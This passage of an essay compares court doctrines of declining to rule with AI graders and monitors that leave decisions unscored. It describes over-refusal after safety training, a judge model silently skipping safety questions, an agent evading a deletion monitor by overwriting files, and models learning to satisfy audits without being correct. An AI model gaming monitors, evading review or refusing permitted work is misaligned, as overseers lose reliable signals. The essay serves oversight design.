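| Count it as a pass | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |

The first and third treatments count a decision the overseer refused to score as if the overseer had judged it. A programmer may choose one of them without noticing, for instance by letting the software fill empty cells with zeros.

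Dropping the answer comes closest to a true refusal, but it isn't neutral either, because it helps bad answers and hurts good ones. If the fourth answer was bad, dropping it removes the 0.5 push away from it that a correct score of 0 would have given the model. If it was good, dropping it removes the 0.25 push toward it that a correct score of 1 would have given.

This matters most if the model can influence whether the judge gives a score. Suppose a judge leaves blank any mathematical proof it can't follow. Training then discourages wrong proofs that are clear but not wrong proofs that are obscure, so over many rounds the obscure ones persist. The developer can fix this by scoring clarity as a separate criterion. The problem doesn't arise if the judge refuses because of the question, since no answer to that question is scored and none gains an advantage over the others.

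### When a whole subject goes unscored

Training can still change a model's answers on a subject that nobody scores, because the same parameters produce its answers on every subject. Its answers on unscored subjects depend on its original training text, its standing instructions and the habits it picks up from scored subjects. A model rewarded for confident answers about programming may also become more confident about medicine, even if nobody scored its medical answers.

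Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, measured a related kind of spillover in a small Brazilian Portuguese model, where training it to refuse harmful requests also led it to refuse harmless ones. They trained the model on example answers instead of rewards. The examples included 1,539 refusals of harmful requests, and the researchers varied how much of the remaining material was general tasks. When general tasks made up 10 per cent of the mix, the model wrongly refused 11 of 34 legitimate requests. At 50 per cent it refused two, and at 60 per cent four.

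The test was small and each mix had only one training run, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Spillover also has limits, as the final model classified texts almost exactly as well as it had before the safety training, averaging 45.1 per cent against 45.0. A neglected subject seems to be most at risk when it resembles one that the developer is training hard.

### The redistricting contest of 2025 and 2026

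Partisan gerrymandering is the clearest recent example of an unjudged area, since *Rucho* barred federal courts from hearing complaints about it. In the summer of 2025, President Trump urged Republican states to redraw their congressional districts before the next census. Texas went first, with a map designed to win Republicans five more seats. California's voters responded by approving a map that could win Democrats five.

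Other states followed. By June 2026, Republicans hoped to gain up to 16 seats from new maps in eight states, and Democrats hoped to gain up to six from new maps in two (Lieb, 2026, *Republicans won the redistricting battle*). About two in five Americans lived in a state with new districts.

Erwin Chemerinsky's February 2026 column *The gerrymandering mess* calls the contest "the direct result" of *Rucho*, which goes too far. He includes Utah, though a judge imposed the new map there after a successful legal challenge to the old one. Michigan Public (2025) notes that states often redrew their districts between censuses in the 1800s and early 1900s. Texas also did it in 2003, when federal courts still accepted gerrymandering claims. And *Rucho* had been the law for six years before Trump made his request. The decision removed a legal risk that might have restrained the people who started the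 contest, and it let them say openly what they were doing.

The gerrymanders achieved less than intended. *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (Cameron, 2026) reported that Republicans lost all nine of their redrawn districts that forecasters had rated as toss-ups or leaning Democratic. Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 House seats. But *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* (Rakich, 2026) estimates that Republicans still won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. Those seats didn't affect control of the House in this landslide, but they could in a close election.

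### For party, not race

Federal courts still strike down maps that sort voters by race. In much of the South, however, most Black voters support Democrats and most white voters support Republicans, so a line that breaks up a Democratic district may also break up a Black one. Whether the map is legal then depends on the mapmaker's motive, and since *Rucho* mapmakers have been able to say their motive was partisan without federal courts striking down the map for that reason.

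In *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people who challenge an electoral map as a racial gerrymander lose if either race or politics could explain its lines, because they must rule out politics as the explanation.

Texas relied on this defence. A three-judge trial court held a nine-day hearing. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Judge Jeff Brown, a Trump appointee, wrote a 160-page opinion that found "substantial evidence" of racial gerrymandering. According to SCOTUSblog, Texas answered that it had drawn the map for purely political and partisan reasons. In December 2025 the Supreme Court let the state use the map. Chemerinsky lists the Court's reasons: the trial court had not presumed that the legislators acted in good faith, nobody had produced another map that met the state's partisan goals, and the election was too near.

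He points out a flaw in the second reason. If the legislature could reach its partisan target only by sorting people by race, no lawful alternative map would exist, and the challengers would lose because the state had relied on race so heavily. Justice Kagan made a similar point in dissent, writing that the lack of such a map "does not make the direct evidence of race-based decisionmaking go away".

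The Supreme Court reversed the trial court's ruling outright in *Abbott v. League of United Latin American Citizens* on 27 April 2026. Three justices dissented from the order, which was a single unsigned paragraph, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court reinstates Texas congressional map previously rejected over racial gerrymandering*.

The Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) came two days later and went further. A judge had found in 2022 that Louisiana's map, in which Black voters were a majority in one of six districts, probably violated the Voting Rights Act. The legislature therefore drew a second such district, shaped to protect the state's leading Republicans in Congress. The Supreme Court struck down the new map as a racial gerrymander by six votes to three, because in its view the Act had never required the second district. It also changed the test for claims under the Act,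 so that challengers must now produce a map that meets all of the state's legitimate aims, including its partisan ones, and prove that party loyalty doesn't explain why Black and white residents vote differently.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, reasonably worried that if federal courts hear complaints about race but not about party, Democrats have a motive to present a partisan complaint as a racial one. But a legislature has the same motive to present a racial map as a partisan one, and the new test guards mainly against partisan complaints presented as racial ones.

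Alito also took the Court's refusal in *Rucho* to decide whether partisan gerrymandering was lawful as a reason to treat it as lawful. In that 2019 case, the Court had called the practice "incompatible with democratic principles" and declined to judge it only because the justices found no legal standard for doing so. Seven years later, in *Callais*, Alito wrote that courts "must treat partisan advantage like any other race-neutral aim", as a permissible purpose that states may pursue as they wish. Kagan complained in her dissent that a state now "need do nothing more than announce a partisan gerrymander".

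States acted on the ruling within weeks. Louisiana eliminated a majority-Black district held by a Democrat, and Tennessee split up another in Memphis. The county that includes Memphis had brought *Baker v. Carr*.

The same thing could happen to an AI grader's criteria. Suppose a developer has stopped scoring flattery but still scores honesty, and a model tells a user that her hopeless business plan is brilliant. An engineer who likes the model's high satisfaction ratings can argue that the answer counts as flattery and so shouldn't be scored. If the grader accepts this argument whenever an answer is both flattering and dishonest, it will stop catching the most common kind of lie. The developer should fail any answer that fails a scored criterion, even if the answer also fits an unscored category.

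### Are the other bodies still open?

Defenders of *Rucho* reply that state courts, independent commissions and Congress can also restrain mapmakers, and that these bodies have more right than federal judges to choose a standard of fairness.

State courts and politicians did restrain some mapmakers in 2025 and 2026. Virginia's supreme court threw out a map that could have won Democrats up to four seats, even though voters had approved it. In Indiana, South Carolina and Maryland, the state senate stopped a new map after the lower house had passed it. Republicans in Kansas and Democrats in Illinois resisted pressure from their own parties to start redrawing.

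But the other bodies proved unreliable. North Carolina's highest court had already stopped hearing such claims after its majority changed party. California's voters set aside their independent commission until 2030. Florida's voters banned gerrymandering in the state constitution in 2010. The Kiowa County Press reports that Governor Ron DeSantis agrees that his new map violates parts of that constitution, but argues that the ban is invalid, partly because of *Callais*. Congress could outlaw gerrymandering in House elections, but a 2021 bill that would have required independent commissions passed the House and failed in the Senate.

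A state can restrain only itself. California's commission could not constrain Texas, so Democrats would have lost seats in Congress if California had kept it, and voters gave it up in response to the Texas map. A federal rule would have bound both states. Competing AI developers are in a similar position. If no outside evaluator scores flattery, a company that trains it out of its model may lose users to one that doesn't. An overseer that leaves a question to other bodies should therefore check whether any of them can bind all the competitors.

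### A law built around a gap

People sometimes create a gap in review on purpose. In 2021 Texas banned most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy, although Supreme Court precedent then protected the right to an abortion for months longer. Clinics would normally have sued the officials who enforce such a ban and asked a federal judge to block it in advance, so Texas forbade its officials to enforce this one. Instead, it let almost any private person sue anyone who performed or assisted an illegal abortion and collect at least $10,000.

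Abortion clinics in Texas could not know who would sue them under the state's new ban, so they had almost nobody to sue to block it. The US Supreme Court cited these procedural difficulties when it voted five to four to let the law take effect. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson*, in December 2021, it allowed the clinics to proceed only against certain licensing officials. The Texas Supreme Court then held that those officials couldn't enforce the law either, which ended the challenge. Most clinics had stopped providing the banned abortions as soon as the law took effect, because a few lawsuits could ruin them even if they won. The ban was therefore effective for months without the US Supreme Court deciding whether it was constitutional.

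The Texas legislators had studied what triggers review and avoided it. An AI agent can learn to do the same without planning to. Suppose a monitor checks every command that deletes a file, and the agent is short of disk space. The monitor blocks the agent from deleting old files but lets it overwrite them with empty ones, so training will favour overwriting. The monitor's rule should cover any command that destroys data.

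### Two safety questions without a score

A gap in scoring can arise without anyone intending or even noticing it. Menezes and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude as the LLM judge for a benchmark of open-ended questions in Portuguese, with scores from 1 to 10. Claude gave no score on two of the six safety questions, whatever the tested model had answered, apparently because Claude's own safeguards against harmful requests stopped it from grading.

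The software received a normal response with a note that the judge had refused, so no error appeared. It averaged the remaining scores, so the published safety average covered four questions instead of six. The researchers then searched their records and found the same gap in all eight earlier reports that used the benchmark.

The researchers' own model averaged 9.00 on the four scored questions, and a competitor averaged 9.75. If each of the two missing scores could be anything from 1 to 10, the averages over all six questions would fall in these ranges.

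| Model | Average on four questions | Lowest possible on six | Highest possible on six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manacá-1B-Instruct-2 | 9.00 | 6.33 | 9.33 |
| Tucano2-qwen | 9.75 | 6.83 | 9.83 |

The two ranges overlap almost completely, so the benchmark can't show which model is safer. The missing questions are also unlikely to be typical. If a judge's safeguards block the most dangerous-looking requests, the average leaves out the questions that matter most in a safety test.

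The researchers corrected the reports by printing the number of scored questions beside each average and adding a count of the judge's refusals. Their main safety result came from a separate test of 218 requests, so this gap didn't undermine it.

### Do models behave worse where nobody scores them?

There is little direct evidence about what happens to decisions that nobody scores. The nearest example is Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot, which still lied about the cheaper dishwasher that its evaluator never saw, but that evaluator did give a score, based on incomplete information. The Manacá experiment shows that training on one kind of request changes how a model treats another, but it used example answers and no judge. Neither experiment compared the same subject with and without scoring.

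Theory suggests that the effect of leaving a matter unscored depends on whether it is part of a scored task. If nothing the model does on a subject earns reward, training gives it no reason to exploit the gap, and its behaviour there should change with whatever it learns elsewhere, for better or worse. But if a programming agent earns reward for passing tests and none for readable code, it should sacrifice readability whenever that helps with the tests. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that employees have the same incentive when an employer pays only for the parts of a job that are easy to measure.

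The redistricting example is a better guide to how developers will behave than to how models will. Legislators knew which claims the courts would refuse to decide and planned accordingly. A model in training usually can't know which subjects outsiders don't score, but the company training it does. The company can move its staff and computing power to the subjects that outsiders score, and describe its failures as belonging to unscored subjects.

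A developer could partly answer this question by training two copies of a model on the same requests, leaving one subject unscored for the second copy. People would then grade both copies on that subject without knowing which was which. If the second copy did much worse, the developer could weigh the harm from refusing to score against the harm from bad scores. The developer should repeat the test with an unscored part of a scored task, where the effect would in theory be larger.

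### What should come with a refusal

An overseer should announce in advance what happens to a case it doesn't score. In training, the safest default is to drop the case, and to look for another criterion if the model's own answer caused the refusal. In a release review, the default should not let a developer gain by leaving a risk unmeasured. Whatever the default, a refusal must not be counted as approval, the way the refusal in *Rucho* later was in *Callais*.

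Overseers should also publish how often they refuse in each subject, because an overall figure can hide frequent refusals in one of them. The Portuguese benchmark has nine categories, and if each has six questions, the judge gave scores for 96 per cent of all questions but only 67 per cent of the safety questions. Separate counts would also help with the problem Rehnquist left open, because nobody can tell occasional refusals from a general policy without knowing how many there were.

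Somebody has to keep checking a model's answers on a subject that the overseer refuses to score, as monitors check the reasoning that OpenAI keeps out of the reward. For example, people could grade 200 of these answers from each new version of the model and keep the grades out of training. If the share of bad answers rises sharply from one version to the next, the overseer should reconsider its refusal.

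Finally, a refusal should expire. *Rucho* has no end date, so the people who benefit from it never have to defend it again, while its opponents must persuade the Court to overrule itself. An AI overseer could let each refusal lapse after six months or when the next major model is released, whichever comes first. It would then have to score the decision or publish a new reason for refusing, based on current evidence.

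A refusal to score can also end when certain facts change. Kagan described the old tests under the Voting Rights Act as "built-in sunset clauses", because they applied only where people of different races still lived apart and voted differently. If an overseer refuses to score a decision because raters disagree, it could set a required level of agreement at that time and end the refusal once new raters reach it.

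## What can an overseer do short of refusing?

A court that can't judge a question well doesn't always have to refuse it. It can check how somebody else reached the decision, ask another body to answer part of the question, or give weight to another body's judgment when it rules. An overseer that used these methods would leave fewer decisions unscored, though with each method a bad decision can go unnoticed because the procedure was sound.

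### Reviewing the examiners

A University of Missouri medical school dismissed Charlotte Horowitz in her final year. Her teachers were unhappy with her work with patients, her attendance and her hygiene. The school let her appeal by having seven practising physicians examine her. Two recommended that she graduate on time, two that the school drop her at once, and three that she stay on probation.

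In *Board of Curators v. Horowitz* (1978), a dismissed student argued that her school owed her a formal hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because the school had warned her repeatedly and its decision was "careful and deliberate". Justice Rehnquist compared the dismissal to a professor's choice of a grade. Both depend on an expert's view of a student's work over time, and a hearing with witnesses is a poor way to check that. A suspension for misconduct usually depends instead on whether the student did a particular thing.

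Scott Ewing went further and challenged the decision itself. He was in a six-year medical programme at the University of Michigan when he scored 235 on a national exam, the lowest score in the programme's history. The pass mark was 345. The university dismissed him without letting him retake the exam, although it had routinely let other students do so. In *Regents v. Ewing* (1985), Justice Stevens wrote for a unanimous Court that judges may override an academic decision only if it departs so far from accepted norms as to show that the faculty "did not actually exercise professional judgment". Ewing lost because the faculty had considered his whole record, which was weak in other ways too.

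In both cases the judges left it to the faculty to judge the student's ability, and checked whether the faculty had actually assessed it. A grader can likewise check how work was done when it doesn't understand the work itself. Suppose an AI agent writes a review of research on a rare disease. The grader may not know whether the conclusion is right, but it can check whether the agent opened the papers it cites, searched for contrary results and reported the ones it found. It can score those steps and leave the conclusion unscored.

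The overseer should check them in the record of the agent's actions, such as files opened and searches run, and keep the chain of thought out of the score, as OpenAI's rule requires.

Horowitz's appeal also shows that even a careful procedure can settle little. Seven physicians assessed her and reached three different recommendations. The Court could confirm that the school had considered her case carefully, but not that she would have been a bad doctor.

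### Asking one question

In 2016 somebody at a protest in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, threw a hard object and badly injured a police officer. The officer sued DeRay Mckesson, who had helped organise the protest, for leading it carelessly. A federal appeals court let the suit proceed because it concluded that Louisiana law would probably allow it. In *Mckesson v. Doe* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court told the appeals court to ask Louisiana's highest court first, a procedure called certification. If state law didn't allow the suit, nobody would need to decide whether the First Amendment's protection of speech and protest barred it. The Louisiana court replied in 2022 that state law could allow such a suit, so the federal judges still had to address the constitutional question.

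A court can also send a question to an expert agency, under a doctrine called primary jurisdiction. In *United States v. Western Pacific Railroad* (1956), the Army had shipped napalm bombs by rail without their fuses and bursting charges. The railroads charged the rate for incendiary bombs, and the Army wanted to pay the lower rate for gasoline in steel drums. The Supreme Court held that the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated rail rates, should decide first. Whether the incendiary bomb rate covered bombs without fuses depended on why bombs cost more to ship, and the commission knew more about that than a judge did.

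An AI grader could use both procedures. If a rubric forbids "medical advice" and an answer repeats the dosage printed on a packet, the grader can ask the rubric's author whether that counts. It should then apply the reply to every similar answer. If an agent says it has fixed a security flaw, the grader can score the rest of the work itself and have a security tester attack the program. It should consult the author because she has the authority to say what her rule means, and the tester because he knows how to break into programs.

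Referral differs from ordinary escalation, in which a judge with low confidence hands over the whole case. A grader making a referral has to write down a specific question, and it still gives the final score. Writing the question also helps show whether the difficulty is about a rule, a fact or something else.

The main drawback of referring a question is delay, and somebody has to decide what happens in the meantime. In the clinics' challenge to the Texas abortion ban, a federal appeals court referred the question about the licensing officials to the Texas Supreme Court, and the ban stayed in force for the two months that court took to answer. An overseer that refers a question about an irreversible action should normally hold the action until it gets an answer.

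### Germany decides anyway

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has no political question doctrine. If a case meets the procedural requirements, the judges decide it, but they often allow the government wide discretion.

In September 1977 the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, the head of West Germany's employers' federation, and demanded the release of eleven prisoners. His son asked the Federal Constitutional Court to order the government to accept. An American court might well have called this a matter for the executive, but the German judges ruled within hours. They held that the constitution obliges the state to protect every human life but that the government could choose how, partly because a fixed duty to give in would let terrorists predict the state's response. The kidnappers killed Schleyer two days later.

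In 1984 the court likewise decided a challenge by the Green Party's members of parliament to new American nuclear missiles in West Germany. It upheld the government's consent and left the military assessment to the government unless that assessment was obviously arbitrary. This differs less from American practice than it seems to, because when citizens had complained about the same missiles a year earlier, the judges found no legal criteria for deciding whether the missiles made a Soviet attack more likely. But the German approach requires judges to state the duty and its limits, so that a later government knows when it has exceeded them.

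An overseer that defers in this way fails a decision only if the decision breaks a stated limit. In training, it should give every decision within the limits the same reward. For instance, a hospital may require an AI system to protect patients' records but let the system choose how. The overseer would fail any method that exposes the records and score the others equally.

Unlike a refusal, a deferential pass still carries the prestige that worried Bickel, because few people who hear that a court upheld a policy will ask how closely the court examined it. An overseer should therefore report "within the limits" separately from "good".

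### Two rulings on Anthropic

In 2026 two American courts reviewed the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and one deferred far more than the other. The Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, wanted to use the company's model Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could not do any business with it.

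Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that each law has its own route to court, so Anthropic brought two cases. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the litigation.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled first, on 27 August, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). She closely examined the evidence behind the designation. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo written after Hegseth's announcement. In it, the government warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic had given undisputed evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new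 model before deploying it. In court the government stopped relying on that danger and argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version.

Lin also found faults in the procedure. The Pentagon's rules required its under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it instead. The law also required a discussion of milder measures, and the record contained none. The day after the designation, Michael emailed the company about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public, and that the company didn't meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk "even according maximum deference". She left the Pentagon free to buy from another supplier.

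A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would do what it needed. The majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

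| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk, under the law applied | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | sabotage, or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Due beforehand, since nothing was urgent | Prompt notice and a chance to respond were enough |
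| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The different wording could explain the different results on what counts as a supply-chain risk. "Adversary" and "subvert" suggest an enemy acting in secret, while "any person" and "manipulate" could cover a supplier that openly limits its product. CCIA reports that the D.C. Circuit's majority read the second law as requiring no bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She objected that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable would count as a risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements supported a different reading.

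The courts drew opposite conclusions about the government's motive from the same history, so wording can't explain their disagreement. The majority's reasoning, which Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces at length, is that the Pentagon included Anthropic in a $200 million contract in 2025 even though the company had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and acted against it only when negotiations failed. Lin reasoned that Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and that officials first mentioned such a risk after the dispute reached the newspapers.

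The timing can't show whether the refusal or the criticism led to the designation, because Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the contract term and criticised the government publicly. Hegseth's ultimatum two days earlier supports the majority, since he tied the designation to the contract term. His accusations of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in the announcement support Lin. The courts also asked slightly different questions. Lin asked whether the criticism was a substantial motive and then made the government prove that it would have acted anyway, while the D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the designation. Lin was also judging the wider bans, including Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government conceded no statute authorised.

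Neither court refused the case. The D.C. Circuit ruled on each of Anthropic's claims and rejected them, although its sentence about the President sounds like the political question doctrine. A refusal would have left the meaning of the law open. The ruling settled, for now, that a company can be a supply-chain risk without intending any harm, which applies to every other technology supplier too.

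On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not acted by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Did anybody use the expertise?

Before either ruling, Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* argued that officials should earn deference by using their expertise. This is close to the rule in *Ewing*, which required the faculty to have exercised professional judgment. Judges defer to the Pentagon about military technology because its specialists know more than judges do. If the specialists played no real part in a decision, judges no longer have that reason to defer. Lin's findings about who wrote the memo, and when,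 suggest that the specialists played little part here.

The reply is that judges can't easily tell whether an official's worry is informed. At the hearing in the D.C. Circuit, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If even a model's makers find its behaviour hard to predict, a judge has little basis for calling an official's worry about it uninformed. A short memo may also mean that the officials were in a hurry or already knew the subject well. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that invoking "national security" can't end judicial review, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. His organisation, the America First Policy Institute, supports the administration's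 position.

Judges can see that the wrong official wrote an assessment, or that its main factual claim was false, without understanding the model. It is easier for them to tell whether anyone used expertise than whether that person used it well. But officials may learn to pass this test by producing thicker files. A future secretary could, for example, order the same designation but wait six weeks and attach a two-hundred-page file.

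The D.C. Circuit's sentence about the President also rests mainly on authority. Voters chose a President to weigh military risks, whether or not he is good at it. But Congress limited his authority over suppliers under this law, so a court still has to work out what those limits are, and Katsas and Henderson disagreed about them.

An overseer that defers should record whether it is relying on expertise or authority. If a grader accepts a security model's opinion that a program is safe, it is relying on expertise, and it should check that the security model ran the program. If the grader accepts a user's choice to spend her savings on a bakery, it is relying on her authority, so she doesn't have to show any knowledge of baking.

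### Deference to audit

Caputo's proposal of "deference to audit" tries to make the use of expertise visible, by having a court that can't judge a technical conclusion look at the testing behind it. An overseer could do the same with an AI system's work by asking four questions:

1. Did somebody set the standard before seeing the results?
2. Do the tests resemble the situations in which people will rely on the conclusion?
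3. Does the report include the tests that failed?
4. Can somebody else repeat the tests from the records and get the same results?

An audit requires evidence that somebody else can check, which is more than *Ewing* required. In that case, a faculty could satisfy the Supreme Court by thinking seriously about a student. An audit would have exposed the main weakness in the Pentagon's memo, which was that nobody had tested whether Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model.

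One objection to auditing the process is that people can follow a good process and still be wrong. Suppose 20 per cent of an AI system's technical conclusions are wrong. An audit passes 90 per cent of the sound ones, but it also passes 60 per cent of the wrong ones because many mistakes leave no trace in the records. Out of 1,000 conclusions, 720 sound ones and 120 wrong ones pass. About 14 per cent of the conclusions that pass are therefore wrong, compared with 20 per cent before the audit, which is a much smaller improvement than the word "audited" suggests.

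The audit can become less informative if the developer uses it as a reward, because the system may learn to produce records that satisfy the auditor without making fewer mistakes. If wrong conclusions start passing the audit as often as sound ones, 720 sound and 180 wrong ones pass. The error rate among those that pass is then back at 20 per cent, so passing the audit is no longer evidence that a conclusion is sound. To notice this, someone has to keep investigating a random sample of audited conclusions in depth and count how many are wrong.

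A bad process can also produce a sound result. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had labelled Hesai, a sensor maker, a "Chinese military company" without giving it proper notice. According to Lin's opinion, the appeals court sent the decision back but left the label in place because the errors were only procedural. An overseer that finds a missing test can similarly return the work and ask for the test without marking the conclusion wrong. Whether anyone may rely on the conclusion in the meantime should depend on how much harm it could do.

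### A proposed research direction

Suppose a company's research model proposes that the safety team stop improving its monitors and instead spend six months and $3 million training models to report their own hidden aims. The proposal relies on a small pilot in which the method worked. Nobody knows whether it would work at full scale, and experienced researchers disagree about whether it is promising. Waiting for the outcome wouldn't fully settle whether the proposal was the better choice, since the team would never see what six more months of work on the monitors would have produced.

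An overseer can still do a good deal without scoring the direction itself.

| Method | What the overseer does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Check the process | Looks in the logs for the papers the model read and the alternatives it compared | "Read the cited papers. Did not search for failed attempts. Direction not scored." |
| Ask the rule's owner | Asks the head of research whether the team may stop work on monitors that current products use | The question, the answer, who gave it and when |
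| Ask a specialist | Has an engineer check the budget | "Needs 2 million processor-hours at $2 each. $1 million short." |
| Decide with deference | Fails the plan only if it is unworkable or breaks a stated limit | The limits, and "within them" or "outside them", with no ranking against other plans |
| Audit the tests | Reruns the pilot against a standard set beforehand | Both results, the standard, and any failed runs that the proposal left out |

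The order of the checks matters because some answers make other checks unnecessary. If the head of research replies that the team must keep working on the monitors, the plan breaks a limit, and nobody needs to run a second pilot. If she allows the change, the budget check comes next because it takes the least effort of those left, and the model can correct the shortfall before anyone reruns the pilot.

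Some of these records are also safer to use in training than others. The developer can reward the model for a correct budget, because the model can improve that score only by getting its sums right. Rewarding a pilot whose results are confirmed when someone else reruns it is also fairly safe, if the overseer chooses the conditions. Rewarding literature searches is riskier, since the model can run searches and ignore the results. Under the deferential verdict, every plan within the limits should get the same reward. Otherwise the model would learn to propose whatever directions the overseer likes, and its research advice would repeat the company's own opinions.

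The head of research then decides whether to spend the money. She should see the separate records, because a single line reading "passed review" would suggest that someone had judged the direction to be good. If the project fails, the records will also help her find out why. If a second pilot had succeeded, that would suggest the method doesn't scale. If nobody had searched for failed attempts, another team might already have tried it.
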